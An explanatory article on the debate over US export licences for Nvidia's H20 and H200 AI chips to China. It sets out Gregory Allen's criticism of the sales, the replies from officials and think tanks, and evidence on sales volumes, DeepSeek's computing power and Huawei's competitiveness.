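# Gregory Allen of CSIS on selling Nvidia H20 and H200 chips to China: his criticism and the replies

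## The chips, the export rules and the decisions of 2025 and 2026

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration first tightened these restrictions and then loosened them for two chips made by Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market. Nvidia had designed the first, the H20, for China to fall below the US limits. The second, the H200, is of the same generation but computes more than six times as fast. In both cases the administration wanted a share of the proceeds. Sales were much smaller than either side of the argument had expected, mostly because the Chinese government held its own companies back from buying the chips.

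Gregory C. Allen has been a persistent critic of selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China. He spent three years at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director for strategy and policy and took part in talks about AI with the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army. He then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he directed the Wadhwani AI Center and later became its senior adviser. He held that post when he submitted *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. He told the senators that CSIS takes no policy positions and that he was speaking only for himself. He has since left CSIS, whose page for his podcast episode *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China* lists him as a former senior adviser.

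### What an export control restricts

Under the export controls on chips, a seller must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, before shipping a listed product to a listed destination. How much this restricts trade depends on how BIS handles the applications. The requirement works as a ban if BIS presumes that it will refuse them, but it can allow a large trade if BIS reviews them case by case. In several of the reversals of 2025 and 2026, the chip still needed a licence, but the government changed its mind about granting one.

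Under its export rules, the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, and over later resale from one foreign country to another. The rules count Hong Kong as part of China.

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered a chip only if it was fast both at computation and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 (its leading chip at the time) with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the remaining limits.

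| Chip | Computation (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |

These figures are for the main server version of each chip, and leave out a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles some advertised speeds.

BIS measures computation by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. It multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so a raw count would be highest for the shortest format. The H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368 and the H200 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The main limit in the 2023 rule was 4,800, so the H20 scores about half the limit and the H200 more than three times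 as much. The H20 is also just below 2,400, where a lower tier of the same rule began.

The rule's score leaves out memory, one of the H20's strengths, and much of the dispute over the chip is about that omission. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and moves data to and from it about a fifth faster. Memory capacity and speed often matter more than computing power when a company is running a trained model to answer users (inference) rather than building one (training).

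### The H20: a licence requirement, a reversal and few sales

In March 2025, before the H20 decisions began, Allen published a CSIS report on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei and US export controls. In early April he testified on DeepSeek to a House science subcommittee.

On 9 April 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. CSIS's *Tariffs, Nvidia’s H20 Export Control Exemption, and OMB’s New AI Guidance* summarises the episode of Allen's podcast in which he discussed the report. But on 15 April Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links. The 2023 score had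 left out both features, and this was the first time the government had controlled the chip on the basis of them. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the measure as a bargaining tool in that spring's tariff fight. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

In mid-July the administration reversed its position, and Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licences. In August the administration made the licences conditional on Nvidia and its rival AMD paying the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips concerned. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that a few of Nvidia's customers in China had received licences, but that the government had published no regulation to put the payment into effect.

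Nvidia then shipped hardly any H20s to China. It shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025, according to a second Fortune article (2025), though its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought the next quarter might bring as much as $5 billion in H20 sales if political tensions eased. VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call puts H20 sales for that next quarter at about $50 million, and says large orders did not arrive because of geopolitical trouble and growing Chinese competition. *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter as $57 billion. An H20 reportedly cost about $12,000 at the time, so $50 million would buy roughly 4,000 chips. Before the April licence requirement, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter, so the great majority of the H20s in China arrived when no licence was needed.

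### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Allen testified in the Senate on 2 December 2025. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The easing followed an October summit in South Korea between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

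BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. A presidential proclamation the next day put a 25 percent tariff on a narrower set of chips when they enter the United States. Chips bound for China must enter the country because the rule requires a US laboratory to test them first.

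The fullest early reading of the terms is CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Only two products, they found, fell under both the rule and the tariff: the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter has to meet these conditions:

- Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half the number that US customers have bought.
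- The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay US orders or take manufacturing capacity from them.
- The exporter certifies that no military-linked or blacklisted organisation will get access to the chips, and describes how the buyer screens its own remote users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States confirms that the chips match the application.

Egan and Sanders estimated that the volume cap would allow Nvidia to sell China 850,000 H200s. That is half of the 1.7 million they estimated had gone to US customers, or 85 percent of the roughly two million Nvidia had sold. Including AMD's chip, the total is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. They estimated that it would rise to 2.3 million if the administration licensed every type of chip the rule newly allows, not just the two subject to the tariff. These figures are upper limits based on estimated sales. The cap is also not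 very firm, since the administration can change the rule or approve exports above it.

They were more critical of enforcement. A buyer inside China can pass chips on or rent them out over the internet, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services, so a buyer's promise to screen its users gives little assurance. They thought BIS could partly address this by requiring chips to report their location, and Nvidia was reportedly developing the technology to do so. They were equally doubtful of the promise about US supply, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and the main makers of the memory it needs had sold their output for 2026. That objection is strong for newly made H200s but weaker for any that Nvidia already had in stock.

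Allen and his co-host discussed the January rule in the podcast episode whose page now calls him a former adviser. They also discussed an obstacle that had appeared almost immediately on the Chinese side.

### How many H200s reached China

Chinese customs officers told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, and reportedly discussed exemptions for research and universities. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips. CNAS noted that Beijing used informal guidance instead of a published ban, which let it adjust the flow from month to month.

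The United States had agreed to the sales, but China had mostly refused them. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Caixin reports that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said deliveries had begun but in very limited numbers. The same month the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let some companies buy H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference.

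The best evidence on quantities comes from two Reuters reports of November 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the trade, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress, who was standing in as chief executive, said on the record that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them.

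In his testimony, Allen had put the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000. At $25,000 each, the $2.4 billion in sales that Kress reported would pay for 96,000 H200s. That is roughly consistent with several companies holding 10,000 each, and suggests that tens of thousands of licensed H200s did reach Chinese buyers. The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips at the same price would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the reported sales. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the two people who gave Reuters the number may have overestimated it. The stockpile would at least fit under the January cap.

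The trade was marginal for Nvidia. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue Nvidia announced, and the company had assumed no such income from China in its forecast three months earlier. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) pointed out that the halt came despite Washington's approval. Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to weaker products that comply with the US limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards.

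### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without buying them under licence, by renting them in a data centre abroad or buying smuggled ones. The sales figures above include neither channel, and in late 2026 both drew more attention in Washington than the licensed trade did.

BIS acted first against renting, with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. A BIS (2026) announcement dated 15 November said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing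 power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across the site and any others that work with it as a single system. An H200 has 15,832 points, so the threshold is about 758 H200s, which is small for a modern data centre.

Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It is in dispute whether such rental was lawful before November, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about earlier arrangements contestable.

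Smuggling was the main subject when Huang, by then back as chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by speaking of smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked in her opening statement why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security, a complaint that also covers the sales Washington had approved. Huang acknowledged the smuggling, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

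According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that had blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating.

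Prices suggest that the unofficial market is active, but they do not show how large it is. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, and servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan. The Blackwell offers point to evasion of US rules, since Washington has not approved that generation for China. An H200 on the same market may have been obtained in violation of US export controls, or it may have a valid US licence and have been smuggled past Chinese customs.

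American policy on direct sales has formally stayed the same since January 2026. An exporter can apply to send H200s to China, and BIS will consider the application on its merits. Morrison Foerster does not list a repeal of that policy among the changes in the November rule. In practice, Nvidia is not shipping any H200s to China. Congress is considering tighter controls, and the Banking Committee wants to hear next from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

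## Would the chips help DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers?

Allen's case against the sales depends on the claim that Chinese developers are short of computing power and that more Nvidia chips would let them build better models and serve more users. In January 2025, many people thought DeepSeek had refuted this. The company, a small laboratory owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024 and reported a very low training cost. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Allen replied in March 2025, arguing in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek's success came largely from a mistake in the first export controls.

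### The A800 and the H800

The export controls of October 2022 still allowed sales of fast chips if the links between chips were slow. Officials had expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds its chips with spare parts and tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off a defective section and sell the rest. It blew fuses on the A100, its leading chip until the H100, to slow the links without slowing computation, and sold the result in China as the A800. Nvidia also slowed the links on the H100 to make the H800, which took some minor redesign.

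Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year between. Some of those sales were of chips with little use in AI, so sales of A800s and H800s totaled less than that. The Information found almost no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period, because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones.

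DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier experiments, but many commentators took it for the full cost of a leading AI model. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

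DeepSeek had a reason to say it used H800s whether or not it did, since admitting to H100s would have revealed a breach of US law. Allen thought the claim was credible for V3, because many of the company's engineering tricks make sense only on chips with slow links. But not all of DeepSeek's hardware came through the loophole. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls existed, and SemiAnalysis believed that it also had 10,000 smuggled H100s and 30,000 H20s. This weakens Allen's diagnosis a little, since better rules in 2022 would not have taken the A100s away, but it does not support the idea that DeepSeek managed without advanced chips.

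Allen's strongest evidence is a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, confirms the remark. Allen also attributes to Liang the claim that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power, which Allen read as the extra computing needed when using H800s instead of H100s. The translation does not support that claim. In it, Liang says Chinese laboratories needed twice the computing power because their model designs and training methods lagged, and perhaps twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Unless Allen had another interview in mind, the figure measures a gap in know-how, not the effect of weaker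 chips.

When users rushed to DeepSeek in early 2025, the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new accounts. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Allen thought it far more likely that the company had run out of computing capacity. The timing fits his explanation, but it remains an inference.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

The scarcity of chips can also be used to argue against the controls. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Allen's report, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". If so, selling more chips might even lead Chinese developers to put less effort into innovation.

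Allen granted that the H800's slow links had steered DeepSeek towards particular techniques, but he denied that the controls had caused its push for efficiency. Every leading developer was trying to get more out of each chip, because it could use the computing power it saved to build a better model. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before DeepSeek existed, since a trading firm makes money by being faster than its rivals. This refutes the strong version of Zhang's claim, though scarcity may still have made DeepSeek somewhat better at a few techniques. DeepSeek published those techniques, however, and American companies could apply them to far more hardware.

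Allen also argued that critics of the controls should have compared DeepSeek with how it would have done if it could buy chips freely, not with what they had expected of a Chinese company. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as their American rivals and publishing nearly as many highly cited papers. Allen considered it entirely possible that China would have been ahead by 2025 without the controls. Nobody can test that, but the more modest argument, that a good team would have done better with more chips, is hard to dispute.

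He also argued that selling chips to China left fewer for other buyers, usually American companies, because Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC was able to make. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, described a dinner in 2024 at which he and Elon Musk begged Jensen Huang to take their money. If supply is that short, ending the controls helps China and hurts American developers.

The argument that sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers does not apply to the H20s that Nvidia already held in April 2025, because TSMC had already made them for the Chinese market. Making new H20s would leave fewer chips for American buyers, because the H20 needs the same scarce high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's better chips, and more of it than the H100.

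The administration accepted Allen's premise for the H200 when it made exporters promise to protect American supply. If they could keep that promise, his objection would no longer apply. CNAS gives figures that make this doubtful. TSMC's chief executive had described its most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and the memory maker Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of what its main customers wanted. American purchases of the H200 had levelled off as buyers moved to newer chips, so few of them would miss an H200, but they would miss the Blackwell chip that the same production capacity could have made. The rule also protects only American customers, so a shipment to China can still take capacity from buyers in allied countries.

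In November 2026, Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. By this reasoning, if that number is right and most of the chips were newly made, making them used up scarce capacity without yet helping a developer anywhere.

### The H20 and inference

When Trump defended the 15 percent deal in August 2025, he called the H20 obsolete. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, disagreed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. He conceded that the chip was slow at computation but thought it was very good at running trained models.

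The H20 can generate text for a single user faster than the H100, despite having less computing power, because it reads memory faster. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second and generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens. Computing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, and even the H20 can do enough of them for more than 2,000 tokens a second. Memory speed is therefore the limit for a single user, and most of the H100's extra computing power goes unused.

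Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, so a busy service with short exchanges would get more from the H100. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning make memory more important again, because the chip must also store and reread a separate record for each user.

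In the year before the deal, developers had moved towards models that write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Heim pointed out that such models made the H20 more valuable than it had been when Nvidia designed it, and that developers also use the text they generate to train the next model. He accepted that the chip would do little harm if the only aim of the controls were to stop China from training the largest models. But that defence of the H20 depends on separating training from running a model, and a limit on training alone is difficult to draw when developers run one model to help train another.

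Heim was more concerned about the number of chips than their quality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had estimated Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, while projections were that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s. That number was plausible because Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million in 2024, according to CSIS. But the deal led to so few sales that almost all of any help the H20 has given Chinese developers came before the decision Allen criticised.

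### The H200 and Chinese data centres abroad

The H200 has the computing power the H20 lacks, so it suits training as well as inference. The dispute over H200 sales has therefore mostly been about how many chips China would get and how Chinese companies would use them.

Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* that executives at leading American AI companies were most worried about markets outside the United States and China. They feared that Chinese companies would fill data centres around the world with Nvidia chips and sell AI services at prices no American rival could match, using models inspired by American ones or stolen from them. Allen shared this fear. He said that competition with China was different because its companies were "willing to lose hundreds of billions of dollars just to gain market share" and had state-backed industrial espionage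 behind them. Such companies would not need the best chips, because a service that only runs models can use older ones. Many people had in mind the precedent of solar panels, where subsidised Chinese manufacturers displaced the American pioneers.

In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, former State Department official Chris McGuire estimated that China might buy three million H200s in 2026 if it regained its old share of Nvidia's revenue. He thought this would at least triple the computing power China could add that year and let it start building an "AI Belt and Road" abroad.

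Administration officials told Albergotti that they saw no serious threat to the big American cloud companies. They said that the number of H200s would be too low to matter and that licensing let them control it. They also regarded Chinese products as inferior and hoped that sales would slow Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) adds that the White House saw less risk in the sale because it believed Huawei already offered systems that performed comparably.

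Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a more independent case for calm, although he considered the decision strategically baffling. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), he argued that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model of chip it was. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, had estimated that without limits China would buy more than two million in a year, which would cut the American lead in installed computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand would help the companies that got them but leave a large American lead. Many of those would merely replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

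Phillips-Robins expected few chips to reach China, partly because approvals for the Gulf had been slow. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of Nvidia chips, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000.

| Source | H200s or equivalent | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, in CFR | 3 million in a year | China regains its former share of Nvidia's revenue |
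| Institute for Progress, in Phillips-Robins | More than 2 million in a year | No limit on exports |
| CNAS | 890,000 in total | The cap in the January 2026 rule, for the H200 and AMD's MI325X |
| Nvidia's reported sales | About 96,000 in one quarter | $2.4 billion at $25,000 a chip |

The administration's cap is hard to reconcile with its assurance about low volumes. CNAS estimated Chinese production for 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, the average of two widely differing estimates. The rule would therefore let China buy more than twice what it was expected to make. Those purchases would provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. Egan and Sanders judged that enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time, but they linked the danger of Chinese data centres abroad to a later step, the sale of Blackwell chips.

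The officials and Phillips-Robins were right about how many chips would be sold, and Allen was wrong. He had told Albergotti he was confident that Nvidia would "sell a lot of chips to China", because Huawei's were so poor. But the limits on sales came mainly from Beijing, which could lift them. The H200s sold in the three months to October equal about a quarter of a year's Chinese production on CNAS's estimate, and the reported stock in Hong Kong equals about a year and a half's production. Only tens of thousands of licensed chips have been delivered, too few for the companies that received them to undercut American cloud providers around the world, so Allen's warning about that remains untested.

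### The compute gap in 2026

Estimates of the overall American lead vary with what they count. In the Epoch AI figures that CNAS used, the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025 and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5 percent, which leaves China about 14 percent and gives the United States a lead of roughly five to one. The Institute for Progress put the lead at more than ten to one by the end of that year. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American companies would make at least 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026, though the 2026 figure is a forecast of production and not a count of installed chips. These production figures imply that the lead is growing, which may explain part of the difference between the CNAS and Institute for Progress figures.

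Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power, if the minutes of an investor meeting are genuine. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, which Zhang Yushuo reported in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, and believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power.

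The licensed sales look less trivial when compared with DeepSeek's chip stock. Several large Chinese internet companies reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each in 2026, equal to half of DeepSeek's entire stock. A shipment too small to affect the national balance can still change what one laboratory can attempt.

The minutes fit Allen's account of 2025 well, including his forecast that even very aggressive controls would not give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. But Liang was talking to investors, and a shortage of computing power would help him explain why DeepSeek was behind and justify asking for money. Money had also become a constraint. DeepSeek had just raised $7.4 billion, yet Liang reportedly said that spending all of it on computing would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Unrestricted chip sales would therefore remove only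 part of DeepSeek's disadvantage.

### Military use

Allen has also tied the computing lead to military power. At the Senate hearing of 2 December 2025, he called it "simply nonsensical" to think that the United States could lose its advantage in AI and keep its advantage in military strength, according to New Kerala's *US Sees India as Key AI Partner Amid Growing China Challenge*. The argument applies if the Chinese army can draw on an AI industry that the chips have strengthened, even without evidence that the army has H200s itself.

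There is some evidence for that link. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the CFR collection, wrote that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia chips. He expected the contest for AI markets to be long but thought the military one could peak sooner, since many American commanders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

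Nvidia responded in a statement to Albergotti that its chips are "not weapons, arms, or atomic bombs". That is true, but it doesn't answer an argument about general-purpose technology. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, raised a better doubt when he called it an open question whether AI chips will reshape the military balance at all. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, noted on the same programme that China's leading chipmaker was still using much of its best capacity for smartphone processors, which would be odd if the government expected AI to decide its future.

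If Allen is right about the military stakes, a cap on sales offers limited protection, because a weapons programme can probably manage with far fewer chips than a company that serves hundreds of millions of users. If Washington approved no sales, the programme could turn to smuggled chips or Huawei's.

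## Would selling Nvidia chips hold back Huawei?

Supporters argue that selling the chips to China would weaken Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, by taking away customers. Allen replied that the Chinese government will back Huawei whatever the US government allows Nvidia to sell, and that losing access to foreign factories and equipment has held Huawei back far more than competition from Nvidia has.

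### The case for selling

Nvidia keeps its customers partly through CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips. Nvidia and its customers have put billions of dollars into CUDA, so it already solves problems that users of a rival chip have to solve for themselves. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that switching between the two causes costly delays, so developers who leave CUDA may not come back. On this view, selling H200s keeps Chinese developers writing for American chips, while a ban pushes them to help improve CANN.

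Officials made the same case more bluntly. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said sales would stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself and using it to expand abroad. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

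In *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*, Daniel Castro of the ITIF-affiliated Center for Data Innovation argued that the money Chinese companies spend on Nvidia chips does not go to Huawei. He added that Nvidia expected $15 billion from China in the second half of 2025, which would help pay for research on its next chips.

The research argument now looks weak. The $15 billion never came, yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year with hardly any licensed sales to China. Allen made a similar point about chipmaking equipment companies. The finance chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, told investors that the company forecasts sales from world demand, with no separate assumption for China, because the same chips will be made somewhere.

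The argument about Huawei's revenue is harder to dismiss. ITIF warned against comparing Huawei and Nvidia chip by chip, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and competes with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. Since Huawei can compete this way, it might make good use of extra revenue.

ITIF and Castro also said that China had computing power to spare. Castro cited estimates that Chinese data centres were using only about 30 percent of their capacity. Allen wrote in a March 2025 report for CSIS that much of the idle capacity was scattered across small and medium-sized data centres, which partly supports their argument. But he also cited Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, which found that Huawei's chips were the most likely to be underused because too few useful AI models ran on them. Idle Huawei chips don't show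 that Chinese developers have no use for Nvidia's, and ITIF itself said that demand for the H200 in China was strong.

### Huawei before it lost TSMC

In an August 2025 episode of his podcast, Allen argued that export controls had protected Nvidia. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says*, he said Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia" if the United States had never restricted it. Nvidia blamed the controls for its troubles in China, but Allen thought it should blame Chinese policy. He also compared selling the chips to China to helping a rival in the space race, when American companies could not legally sell computers to the Soviet space programme.

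Allen gave the history behind this in his Senate testimony of December 2025. In August 2018 Huawei launched a smartphone processor made on a 7-nanometre process, only weeks behind Apple. (The number names a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area.) In mid-2019 Huawei launched the first Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until the A100 in 2020. Allen's March 2025 report had instead said that the Ascend 910 was planned for production in 2020, but on either date Huawei was close to Nvidia in manufacturing technology.

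Huawei also had a large market waiting, because the Chinese Communist Party's central office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Then in August 2020 the first Trump administration tightened the restrictions on Huawei under the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which is often refused. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet the demand the order had created.

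The order shows that Beijing wanted to replace American technology well before the controls on AI chips, but it's weaker evidence that Beijing would have wanted this whatever Washington did, because the United States had already restricted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. Allen told the senators that Chinese leaders saw the ZTE case as a turning point. The order covered state bodies, not private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so Nvidia would probably have kept a good part of its Chinese business.

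Allen conceded that the controls had made the Chinese government and Chinese companies keener on self-reliance. But he argued that wanting to replace foreign technology does not mean being able to. He cited the memory maker YMTC, which in 2019 began a full-time effort to replace American technology, involving more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

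The YMTC example is also a problem for supporters of the sales. If Chinese companies find substitutes because they fear losing supply, a licence that Washington can withdraw will not reassure them. The H20 reversals of 2025 must have added to that fear.

### Solar cells, electric cars and submarines

Allen argued more broadly that Chinese industries have caught up without American controls to motivate them. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. American investment helped China's electric car industry. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, and a state-run newspaper later reported that its Shanghai factory bought more than 95 percent of its parts locally. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's competitors, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly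 work for Chinese rivals.

These cases refute the claim that selling to China always slows its own industry but, as Allen said, they do not show that controls would have stopped it. He thought the outcome depended on the market, the complexity of the technology and how a government designs and enforces its rules. He cited a 2024 Bernstein Research review of China's targets for self-sufficiency in chips. In Allen's reading, market and technological complexity predicted China's progress in each part of the industry better than the strictness of US controls did.

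He then asked the senators to imagine that the United States began selling China nuclear submarines without restriction. The argument for chip sales implies that this would be good policy, because American shipyards would earn more money for research and China would invest less in its own submarines. Allen thought it obvious that China would instead add the American submarines to its navy, copy them as fast as it could and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never expect the supply to last.

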